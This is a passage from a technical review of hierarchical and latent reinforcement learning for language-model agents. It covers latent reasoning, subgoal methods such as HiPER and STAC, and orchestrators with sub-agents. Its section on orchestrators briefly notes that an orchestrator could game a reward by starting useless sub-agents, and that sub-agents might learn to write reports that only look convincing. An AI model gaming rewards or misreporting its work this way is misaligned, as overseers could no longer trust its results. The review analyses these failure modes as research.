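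Part of the reward also depends on the decoder's output. If the vectors decode to "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 + 5 = 17", and the final answer is 17, the chain counts as fully coherent because each result is used later. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus up to 0.1 for coherence, and correct formatting earns 0.5. The table gives averages over four sets of maths problems for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

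| Training method | Accuracy | Tokens and latent vectors used |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 54.3% | 25.4 |
| ATP-Latent | 47.7% | 8.4 |
| ATP-Latent without reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 41.7% | 9.3 |
| Answers only | 29.4% | 4.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.9 points, or 0.9 when it rewarded only coherence and format, without checking the answers. ATP-Latent used a third as many steps as written reasoning but was 6.6 points less accurate, so its main advantage is speed.

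Its vectors are not options either, because each one stands for part of a reasoning step and no lower level carries it out over several actions. The stop rule ends the whole hidden chain, whereas the switch in internal RL ends one subgoal and starts another. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) takes a similar approach with reserved tokens that have no ordinary meaning. After a warm-up stage, it applies GRPO to those tokens and the written answer together, giving both the same advantage.

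| Method | Hidden choice | How long it lasts | Reinforcement learning on language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | A code of eight numbers | Until a learned switch fires | No |
| Li, Lang and colleagues | One of 128 codes | One token | Yes |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | A sequence drawn from six codes | The whole response | No |
| Zheng and Lee | A sequence of vectors | Part of a reasoning step each | Yes |
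| *Thinking Without Words* | A sequence of reserved tokens | The whole response | Yes |

### Exploring versus calculating accurately

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why latent reasoning works well on some tasks and badly on others. It starts from published results for Coconut, which scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a task that requires a search through logical connections, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

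Their explanation is that choosing a word removes small errors. If a disturbance shifts a model's activations slightly but "12" is still the most likely token, the next step receives exactly "12". In latent reasoning, the disturbance passes to the next step. In their model, the expected squared error after $M$ steps is

$$\frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^{2}}\; d\sigma^2$$

where $d\sigma^2$ is the error added at each step and $L$ is the factor by which a step stretches existing errors. After six steps with $L = 1.2$, the total is about 18 times the error from one step. With $L = 0.8$, it is only 2.6 times and soon levels off, so the problem is serious only if the model doesn't shrink its errors.

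The same commitment to one word makes exploration harder. Zou and colleagues measure commitment with the Symbolic Index, $I$, which is the probability of the most likely token. The gap between the scores (logits) of the top two tokens is at least $\log\frac{I}{1-I}$. At $I = 0.99$ the gap is at least 4.6, so only a large disturbance can change which token ranks first. But if there are four valid options, a model that puts 99% on one of them rarely tries the other three.

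The bound supports only half of the claimed trade-off, because high certainty guarantees a large gap but low certainty doesn't imply a small one. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the model is uncertain, but the gap is 3.9. So a model could, in principle, spread probability over many alternatives and still have a stable first choice.

The experiments fit the theory better than this proof does. The researchers added random noise to GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Written reasoning kept its accuracy until the noise passed a threshold, while latent reasoning got worse from the start. Latent reasoning also lost accuracy faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA, as expected if arithmetic needs more precise states.

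The theory applies most directly to methods that do the calculation itself in latent vectors, such as Coconut and ATP-Latent. Internal RL uses a vector only to set a direction, and the base model still produces ordinary actions and reads the results. A language model that chose its approach in activations and wrote out the arithmetic might get some of the advantages of both, but these experiments don't test that combination.

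Zou and colleagues also argue that latent reasoning needs a curriculum. Coconut's training starts with fully written solutions, then replaces the first step with latent vectors, then the first two, and so on. Without these stages, its accuracy fell from 34.1% to 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below that of a model trained to answer without reasoning. On ProntoQA, another logic test, it fell from 99.8% to 52.4%.

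They present a proof that training without a curriculum must fail, but it assumes that without one the model learns from latent states worse than an expert's. It also covers only imitation of those states, and reinforcement learning could in principle favour the better ones. The proof supports the need for some source of good latent states. A curriculum is one source, but CODI, which instead trains written and latent reasoning side by side and aligns their activations, scored 55.6% on GSM8K-Aug in the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, against 45.3% for Coconut.

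## Do explicit subgoals help agents that act over many turns?

An agent in a house or on a website may have to change its plan because of what it finds, unlike a model writing a single response. It may open a drawer to get a cup, find only a candle, and have to look elsewhere. A subgoal such as "find a cup" remains useful whatever is in the drawer, even though nobody could have predicted the individual turns. Several recent methods train language models to write such subgoals explicitly. They score well, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from the subgoals.

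### What changes when the environment responds

Most of the experiments use two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent reads descriptions of a simulated household and acts through text commands. The six kinds of task are putting an object somewhere, examining one under a lamp, cleaning, heating or cooling one before putting it away, and putting away two objects (called Pick2). In WebShop, the agent reads a product description and has to find and buy a match on a simulated shopping site.

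Observations make both planning and training harder. VinePPO could measure the value of a reasoning step by generating nine continuations from it. To do the same for an agent, the developer would have to restore the environment, such as a house or website, to its state at that step and play out every continuation turn by turn. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, considered repeated sampling at each decision too computationally demanding and trained a critic instead. The transcript also grows with every turn, and much of it soon stops being useful. For example, what an agent found in the first drawer rarely matters twenty turns later.

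### ArCHer: a critic for turns and a policy for tokens

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, divided the problem into two time scales. At the higher level, one whole turn (an utterance) counts as a single action. At the lower level, each token does. A critic learns the value of each turn from the reward and the value of the situation that follows:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

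REINFORCE then trains the tokens within each turn, using the turn's advantage in place of a reward model's score. If an agent asks 20 questions of 10 tokens each, the reward is passed back through 20 turns instead of 200 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also prove worst-case bounds in which a token-level critic's error is larger than a turn-level critic's by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

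One test of ArCHer was Twenty Questions, in which the agent guesses a hidden word from a list of 157 and loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. With GPT-2 as the agent, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

Much of this hundredfold difference probably comes from reusing data. PPO discards its data after each update, whereas ArCHer's critic trains on everything the agent has done so far. In a similar game about cities, training became unstable when Zhou and colleagues kept only the latest 48 games. When they trained on a fixed dataset for Twenty Questions, the best version of ArCHer scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games.

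ArCHer has no subgoals. Its higher level evaluates turns but doesn't choose anything that lasts longer than one.

### HiPER: keep the subgoal or switch

HiPER adds that choice. On every turn, the model writes three things in order:

1. the word KEEP or SWITCH
2. a subgoal, which it copies from the previous turn after KEEP and writes afresh after SWITCH
3. one action

In one example from Peng and colleagues, the agent wrote the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept it while searching three countertops. After picking up a cup, the agent switched subgoals and went to the fridge.

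This is close to an option in the original sense. The subgoal determines which policy the model follows, and the choice between KEEP and SWITCH is a termination rule that the model learns from reward. The main difference is that an option usually comes from a fixed set, while a subgoal can be any short text. One model makes all three decisions, unlike systems with a separate manager and workers.

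The critic has two outputs. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ estimates the return if the model writes a new subgoal now, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,g)$ estimates the return if it continues with subgoal $g$. Peng and colleagues use these estimates to compute a separate advantage for each decision.

**The action.** Suppose subgoal $g_k$ starts at turn $b_k$ and the next one starts at turn $b_{k+1}$. For each turn in between, the method computes

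$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g_k), \qquad \hat A_t^{\text{action}} = \sum_{\ell=t}^{b_{k+1}-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\,\delta_\ell$$

Here $V_{\text{next}}$ is $V^{\text{low}}(s_{t+1},g_k)$ while the subgoal continues and $V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}})$ on its last turn. The sum stops when the subgoal ends, so an action gets credit for leaving the agent in a good position for the next subgoal, but not for how well the agent later carries it out.

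**The subgoal.** The method treats the whole segment as one step. If the segment lasts $d_k$ turns and earns a discounted reward of $\tilde r_k$, then

$$\delta_k = \tilde r_k + \gamma^{d_k} V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_{k+1}}) - V^{\text{high}}(s_{b_k}), \qquad \hat A_k^{\text{subgoal}} = \delta_k + \gamma^{d_k}\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}^{\text{subgoal}}$$

If the agent's chance of success rises from 40% to 60% during the subgoal "find a cup", the first term gives that subgoal 0.2 of credit, ignoring discounting. The rest of its credit comes from later subgoals.

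The decay factor $\lambda$ is 0.95 at both levels. In a 50-turn episode, the final reward would reach a flat agent's first turn with a weight of $0.95^{49}$, or about 0.08. If the agent uses ten subgoals, the reward would reach the first subgoal with a weight of $0.95^{9}$, or about 0.63. This benefit depends on subgoals lasting several turns, because if the agent writes a new one every turn, the reward decays over as many steps as it does for the flat agent.

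**The switch.** Let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and let $\beta_t$ be the probability that the model switches. Then

$$\hat A_t^{\text{switch}} = (q_t-\beta_t)\left(V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose switching to a new subgoal is worth 0.7, keeping the current one is worth 0.5, and the model switches with probability 0.25. The gain from switching is 0.2, so switching has an advantage of $0.75 \times 0.2 = +0.15$ and keeping the subgoal has an advantage of $-0.25 \times 0.2 = -0.05$. Either result makes switching more likely next time, and the rarer choice has the advantage that is larger in magnitude. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages average to zero.

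This rule resembles the termination rule in option-critic, where options shrank to one step because the current option could never be worth more than the best alternative. In HiPER, $V^{\text{high}}$ is an average over the subgoals the model might write, so the current subgoal can be worth more than that average, and the model can learn to keep it. But as the model becomes more certain which subgoal it would write, the average approaches the value of its preferred subgoal. If the model would write nearly the same subgoal again, switching doesn't lower the task reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to keep the old one.

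Peng and colleagues prove that the action advantages in their hierarchical method have no more variance than those in a flat method. The proof assumes an exact critic and a flat method that adds up all the rewards to the end of the episode. With an exact critic, a flat method could also reduce variance by using the critic's prediction at the next step, so the theorem doesn't show that a hierarchy is better than a well-tuned flat method.

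### How much of HiPER's gain comes from the hierarchy?

The most important flat competitor is GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like GRPO, it compares several attempts at the same task. It also finds turns where different attempts reached the same state and compares what the agent did next. If two attempts reach the sink with a dirty cup, and only the one that turns on the tap succeeds, turning on the tap gets extra credit.

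The table shows success rates with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 83.3% |

HiPER also learned quickly. On ALFWorld, it passed 80% after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

These comparisons vary the output format as well as the method, because the flat methods used the common ReAct format, in which the model reasons freely and then acts. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained the flat methods with HiPER's output format, using ALFWorld and a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

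| Training method | ReAct format | Subgoal format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3% |

The format alone raised PPO by 13.1 points and GiGPO by 4.4, but it did not improve GRPO. Each gain is about half of HiPER's lead over that method in the original comparison.

The format may help partly by serving as memory. The prompt shows the agent only its most recent observations and actions, along with its current subgoal. A subgoal such as "put the second cup in the cabinet" preserves information about earlier turns that the agent can no longer read. A plain note could do the same without hierarchical training, but the ablation doesn't include one.

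HiPER's remaining 4.2-point lead over GiGPO could easily be noise, since the standard deviations over three runs were 1.4 and 3.6 points. The lead was largest on cooling tasks. On Pick2, the task that seems to need a hierarchy most, HiPER scored 91.3%, while GiGPO with the subgoal format scored 92.9%.

HiPER also differs in subtracting a penalty from the reward on every turn when the model writes KEEP. Peng and colleagues added the penalty to stop the agent from committing to one subgoal for a whole episode. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached its 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3. Without the penalty it reached 76.6%, below the 81.3% for flat PPO in the same format.

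Peng and colleagues call the penalty small, but an agent that keeps its subgoal on 15 turns loses 4.5, compared with a reward of 10 for success. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. The flat methods had no such penalty, and an equal one per turn might have improved them too. The penalty results have no error bars, but they make it hard to attribute the gains to the hierarchical advantages alone.

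HiPER also needs a good critic. When the researchers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter agent a critic a third of its size, overall success fell to 87.5%, and success on Pick2 fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. The 7-billion-parameter agent still reached 96.1% with a smaller critic.

### STAC: subgoals that last one turn

Peng and colleagues reported that their agents learned to keep a subgoal for several turns. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a different result when they trained smaller models with HiPER's published code. By the end of training, an agent using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped a subgoal after only one turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. Its average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns.

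This is the same collapse seen in option-critic, but in a language model. HiPER's own penalty can't have caused it, because the penalty was zero in these runs.

Their solution, STAC, adds two penalties to the decision to keep or switch. One applies when the model switches after a single turn. The other applies when it keeps a subgoal that has already lasted at least eight turns:

$$\hat A_t^{\text{STAC}} = \bar A_t^{\text{switch}} - 0.1\,c_t^{\text{short}} - 0.1\,c_t^{\text{stale}}$$

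Here $\bar A_t^{\text{switch}}$ is HiPER's switching advantage after normalisation, and each $c$ is 1 when its penalty applies and 0 otherwise. The penalties affect only the tokens that express the decision. They leave the task reward, the critic's targets and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged, whereas HiPER's penalty changes the reward.

Suppose a subgoal has lasted one turn. Ignoring clipping, the average push on the log-odds of switching is

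$$\beta_t(1-\beta_t)\left(\frac{V^{\text{high}}(s_t)-V^{\text{low}}(s_t,g_{t-1})}{\sigma}-0.1\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation used in the normalisation. Switching becomes more likely only if the estimated gain is greater than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the same kind of margin that Bacon and colleagues added to option-critic. Once a subgoal has lasted eight turns, the −0.1 becomes +0.1 and favours switching. From the second turn to the seventh, STAC changes nothing.

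The table gives average success over three runs, using the best checkpoint from each.

| Training method | ALFWorld, Qwen3 0.6B | WebShop, Qwen3 0.6B | ALFWorld, Llama 1B | WebShop, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 44.7% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| GiGPO | 59.1% | 51.3% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| HiPER | 83.3% | 61.4% | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| STAC | 91.4% | 69.3% | 52.1% | 17.6% |

Three runs leave a lot of uncertainty. With the Qwen model on ALFWorld, STAC led HiPER by 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 16. At the final checkpoint, the interval just included zero. The Llama result on ALFWorld is more convincing, with a lead of 23.5 points and an interval from 10 to 37.

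Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also tested each penalty separately, using the Qwen model on ALFWorld.

| Penalties | Success | Turns that dropped a one-turn subgoal | Turns that kept a stale subgoal | Average subgoal length | Success on Pick2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 turns | 23.1% |
| Early switching | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 turns | 68.5% |
| Stale subgoals | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 turns | 27.5% |
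| Both | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 turns | 81.1% |

Each penalty clearly reduced the behaviour it targeted. The penalty for early switching seems to account for most of the improvement in success, but three runs are too few to reliably distinguish the success rates of these versions.

Keeping subgoals for longer does not always improve results. When the researchers raised both penalties from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent dropped a one-turn subgoal on only 2% of turns, but success fell from 91.4% to 87.5%. They chose 0.1 because it worked best on this ALFWorld validation test, so the 91.4% is probably a little high. They then used the same value for WebShop and Llama.

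### What the one-turn subgoals imply

HiPER clearly beat both flat methods on ALFWorld with the small Qwen model even though most of its subgoals lasted only one turn, so long-lasting subgoals can't explain most of its advantage in these runs. One run is particularly hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, because the agent succeeded on 81% of the validation tasks even though, by the end of training, the model followed the required format on only 1.6% of turns and the software could rarely read its decision to keep or switch subgoals. On WebShop, HiPER's lead over GiGPO was within the range of noise.

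HiPER differs from GRPO and GiGPO in other ways that could help. It has a critic, it assigns credit separately to different parts of the output, and the model writes down its subgoals. The comparison doesn't include flat PPO with the same format, which would have both a critic and written subgoals. Since that version did well in the earlier ablation, leaving it out may make the hierarchy look more important than it is.

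STAC's improvement over HiPER is better evidence for persistence, because the two methods share the same format, critic and model. Almost all of the gain with Qwen on ALFWorld came from Pick2, where success rose from 23% with HiPER to 81% with STAC. On the other five kinds of task, the two methods were within about 3 points of each other. Persistence should matter most on Pick2, since the agent has to finish with one object and then start again with another. But HiPER's success rate on Pick2 had a standard deviation of 31 points across runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

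Some simpler fixes remain untested, such as forbidding a switch on the first turn after a new subgoal or changing the subgoal at fixed intervals. In the robot experiments by Nachum and colleagues, keeping the same policy in control for several steps provided much of the benefit of a hierarchy.

### Better credit without subgoals

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, improved a flat agent by assigning credit after the episode. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model the successful outcome and measures how likely each earlier action then seems. The score $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is a typical probability for the tokens in the action, given that outcome. The method divides it by the average score for the episode:

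$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

If three actions score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.8, and dividing each score by the average gives ratios of about 1.13, 1.13 and 0.75. HCAPO clips extreme ratios, multiplies each ratio by the final reward, normalises the result and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Scoring the actions takes 8.3% of the training time because the model reads existing text and doesn't generate any.

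With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. When Tan and colleagues spread credit across neighbouring steps, the ALFWorld result rose to 96.9%, close to HiPER's 97.4%. This smoothing gives nearby actions shared credit, as a segment would, but the agent doesn't write subgoals or decide whether to switch them. HiPER's published WebShop score is still 9.5 points higher than HCAPO's.

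Comparisons across papers are unreliable. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scores 85.4% on ALFWorld in the HiPER paper and 77.6% in the HCAPO paper. For PPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures are 68.2% and 54.4%. GiGPO's WebShop score also differs, at 75.2% and 72.8%. These differences in baseline scores can be larger than the improvements the papers attribute to their methods.

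### Subgoals as a way to shorten the transcript

Other methods use subgoals to decide what the agent can forget. *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had the model check after each action whether it had completed its subgoal. When it had, the system replaced the details of that segment with a short record of the subgoal and its last observation. In one task, the agent had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. After it placed the first roll, its record showed that this part was finished, so it searched for the second. A version without subgoals lost track and went back to the first roll.

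HIPIF also penalises errors that simple rules can detect, such as naming an object that isn't in the room or repeating an action that changes nothing. These penalties give the agent more feedback than success or failure alone, without requiring another model to judge its work.

The researchers compared several methods using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. VirtualHome is another household simulator, and ScienceWorld is a set of text-based science experiments.

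| Training method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.9% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| GiGPO | 93.8% | 60.9% | 58.1% |
| HiPER | 88.3% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| HIPIF | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

Here HiPER did worse than GiGPO on all three benchmarks and worse than PPO on two. A competing team ran the comparison using GiGPO's training settings for every reinforcement learning method, which may not have suited HiPER. Still, the result contradicts the idea that adding a hierarchy reliably improves an agent.

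HIPIF's advantage is also hard to attribute to subgoals alone. When Diao and colleagues removed the subgoal structure in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld fell from 99.2% to 87.5%, but that change also removed the shortened transcripts. Removing only the reflection step lowered success to 93.8%, and removing only the extra penalties lowered it to 91.4%. The same subgoal test with a 3-billion-parameter model is less reliable, because all seven ALFWorld figures without subgoals are identical to those listed for PPO and for another flat method, which suggests a copying error.

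The shorter transcripts save computation. With the smaller model, HIPIF used an average of 16,600 input tokens per ALFWorld task, compared with 21,700 for GiGPO. It also took fewer turns, 16.5 instead of 20.7.

### Learning subtasks from demonstrations

HiPER and HIPIF learn by acting in the environment. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GLIDER, which starts with imitation and then applies reinforcement learning to recorded episodes. One model plays two roles, selected by a short prompt. As the planner, it sets a subtask such as "go to the kitchen" and receives the environment's reward for the whole segment. As the controller, it carries out the subtask and receives a reward of 1 for completing it.

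GLIDER follows the feudal rule of reward hiding, since the controller earns its reward for reaching the kitchen even if going there was a mistake. HiPER instead trains every decision on the reward for the whole task. GLIDER's rule works well when an observation can confirm that the agent has reached the kitchen, but it would be harder to apply to a subtask such as "understand why the program crashes".

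*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines subtasks with a running summary. After each action, the model, STEP-HRL, updates a short summary of its progress on the current subtask. It then chooses its next action from the subtask, the summary and the latest observation, without rereading the transcript. When the subtask ends, the planner receives the final summary and the list of completed subtasks.

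With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER. On unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, STEP-HRL scored 75.2 and GLIDER 65.1. Since both methods have a planner and a controller, having a hierarchy can't explain the difference. Zhen and colleagues also report that their model beat the existing methods after imitation learning, before any reinforcement learning. Another language model wrote the subtasks and progress notes for the expert demonstrations, so the agent learned from examples of good decomposition as well as good actions.

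In Diao and colleagues' comparison of 3-billion-parameter models, STEP-HRL scored 92.9% on ALFWorld, slightly below GiGPO's 93.8%. It scored 61.8% on ScienceWorld, above GiGPO's 58.1%.

### Small models and tasks with obvious stages

The language models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. A small model may benefit from a separate field for its subgoal because it would otherwise lose track of what it is doing. A stronger model might keep track in its ordinary reasoning, so the separate field would help it less. None of these studies examines how leading companies train their most capable agents, so they don't show whether explicit subgoals would improve those agents.

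The benchmarks also suit subgoals unusually well. An ALFWorld task such as "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" practically lists its stages, and HiPER's prompt lists every action the agent may take. A programming or research task may have no clear stages at the start, and the agent may discover halfway through that it has been solving the wrong problem. The best ALFWorld scores are also now so close to 100% that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between good methods.

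WebShop is no better a test of long-term planning. Peng and colleagues limited each episode to 15 turns and observed that planning was less pronounced there than in ALFWorld. Yet with the 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER's lead over GiGPO was slightly larger on WebShop (8.1 points) than on ALFWorld (6.6). If the benefit came mainly from organising long sequences of actions, we would expect a larger lead on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld left less room for improvement.

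## Are orchestrators and sub-agents a feudal hierarchy?

In many current systems, an orchestrator model divides a task among sub-agents and combines their reports. This resembles a manager with workers, but a feudal hierarchy also follows two rules. A worker is rewarded for meeting the manager's goal even if the whole task fails, and each level has only the information it needs. Most of the trained orchestrators described here partly follow the information rule. They don't follow the reward rule, because their workers don't learn.

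In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton also distinguish two ways a manager can control workers, by choosing among them or by setting them tasks. Managers in their own system only set tasks, whereas some current orchestrators only choose among workers.

### Managers inside early text generators

Before large language models, researchers built feudal hierarchies into the text generator itself. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, introduced LeakGAN, which has a generator that writes sentences and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator normally gets one score, at the end of each sentence. LeakGAN also gives a manager network the discriminator's internal features $f_t$ for the unfinished sentence. The manager turns these into a goal vector $g_t$, a direction in which the features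 should move, and a worker network picks the next word. The worker's reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(f_t - f_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\right)$$

with $c = 4$. It is 1 if the features moved exactly as the last four goals directed, even if the discriminator then recognises the sentence as fake. LeakGAN therefore follows the reward rule, though its manager sets a new goal at every word.

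When 62 people judged whether news sentences were real, they said yes 55% of the time for LeakGAN's sentences, 24% for SeqGAN's and 65% for real ones. SeqGAN, an earlier system, had no manager, but it also lacked the discriminator's features, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hierarchy helped. The "long" texts were sentences of at least 20 words, and one implausible sample has the American Medical Association announcing the arrest of militants.

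Large pretrained language models replaced text generators of this kind. A pretrained model learns sentence structure by predicting the next token, so it doesn't need a separate manager to provide that structure.

The feudal rules also suit teams of separate agents. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), only the top manager receives the task reward, while the workers act simultaneously and earn rewards for meeting the subgoals they are given. Ahilan and Dayan argue that this makes the workers' behaviour more predictable while all the agents are still learning.

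### Orchestrators that learn while their workers stay fixed

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator called Puppeteer to pick which agent acts next. Each agent combines a model, a style of reasoning (such as critique or summarising) and a set of tools. Only the orchestrator learns. Its reward is 1 for a correct final answer, or a quality score on open-ended tasks, minus a penalty for computation. Puppeteer follows neither feudal rule, because it never sets a subgoal and every agent can draw on the team's shared state.

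*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator to set tasks for workers. The orchestrator proposes a milestone, divides it into subtasks and assigns each one using a profile of every worker's abilities, cost and tools. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and their results inform the next milestone. The orchestrator's reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, what the work costs, and whether each plan is well formed and runs. A plan must produce some outcome to earn the last part of the reward, but nothing checks whether that outcome meets the milestone. Training doesn't change the workers' parameters.

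Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter model both to divide a task and to choose a worker for each part. It can also answer directly. The final reward is

$$R = b\,(1 - 0.1\,\hat c) + (1-b)\,S$$

where $b$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat c$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is a bonus of at most 0.1 for valid plans. A correct answer earns at least 0.9, so cheap wrong answers don't pay. Small extra rewards on each turn help with credit assignment. During training, the orchestrator knows its frozen workers only as numbered labels, which the researchers reshuffle every episode so that it can't simply favour a famous model.

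The agent swarm in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works on a larger scale. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task. The developers added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, a reward for starting sub-agents, because the orchestrator could otherwise settle into doing everything itself. Learned options can fail in a similar way, with one option controlling the whole episode. But an orchestrator can earn $r_{\text{parallel}}$ by starting sub-agents that have nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when sub-agents complete their subtasks. Both extra weights fall to zero by the end of training.

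In a feudal system, the worker gets the reward for completing a subtask, but here the orchestrator gets it, and the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. The developers froze them because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. Freezing also solves the old problem of a manager's experience becoming outdated as its workers learn, but it means the sub-agents can't improve at the tasks the orchestrator sets.

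A frozen sub-agent with an assignment is closer to an option than to a feudal worker. It starts when the orchestrator calls it, follows its own policy and ends when it reports back. The orchestrator has something much like the fixed set of options that Sutton and colleagues studied, except that it can run many at once and write new assignments.

### One good search in a failed project

Suppose an orchestrator has to find out which of three battery makers has the largest factory. It assigns each company to a different sub-agent. Agent A finds the correct figure, B reports an outdated one and C finds nothing, so the final answer is wrong.

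To compare the credit each agent gets, suppose each of the three agents succeeds half the time, independently, and the answer is correct only when all three succeed. On average, one attempt in eight is correct. In a group of eight with one success, GRPO's formula gives the successful attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each failed one −0.38. A feudal reward instead compares each agent's attempt with other attempts at the same assignment, half of which succeed.

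| Training scheme | Agent A | Agents B and C | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reward | +1 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Shared team reward | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Frozen workers | No update | No update | −0.38 |

The shared reward makes A's good search less likely next time. Over many attempts it still favours good searches, because a quarter of them are part of a successful attempt. A good search has an average advantage of $0.25 \times 2.65 - 0.75 \times 0.38$, or about +0.38, compared with −0.38 for a failed search. But three out of four good searches are penalised, so training needs many attempts to average out the noise. With ten such agents, only one good search in 512 would be part of a successful attempt.

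A more elaborate method of sharing the team's reward, such as the Shapley value, wouldn't help A in this attempt. The Shapley value credits an agent with the average amount it adds to every possible subset of the team. If no subset of these three reports leads to the correct answer, A adds nothing to any of them, and its Shapley value is zero. The feudal reward credits A because it measures whether A did what it was told.

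It is hard to check automatically whether a sub-agent has done what it was assigned. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the agent's position showed whether a worker had obeyed. An orchestrator invents its assignments during training, so nobody can prepare a correct answer to each one in advance. Another model could judge the sub-agents' reports, but then the sub-agents might learn to write reports that only look convincing. Developers may freeze their sub-agents partly for this reason and partly because pretrained sub-agents are already fairly capable.

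A feudal worker doesn't lose reward when its manager sets a pointless task. Dayan and Hinton's maze system also protected managers from their workers' mistakes, by updating a manager's estimates only when the levels below had done what they were told. Under that rule, the battery attempt wouldn't count against the orchestrator's plan, because B and C never completed their assignments. None of the four orchestrators above has such a rule.

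### How other methods divide the credit

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how researchers assign credit in teams of language models. An orchestration trace is a graph of all the events in an attempt, including when the orchestrator starts a sub-agent, what messages they exchange and how it combines the results. Of the 84 works the survey collects, 23 assign reward or credit to individual agents, 10 to roles such as planner or critic, 8 to the orchestrator's decisions and 2 to messages. Many of the rest are benchmarks or background works that don't assign credit.

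Some of these methods train the workers as well:

- WideSeek-R1 trains a lead agent and its parallel sub-agents together.
- M-GRPO computes separate advantages for the main agent and its sub-agents.
- DEPART alternates between training a planner and an executor, and combines frequent rewards for each role with an occasional reward for the whole task.

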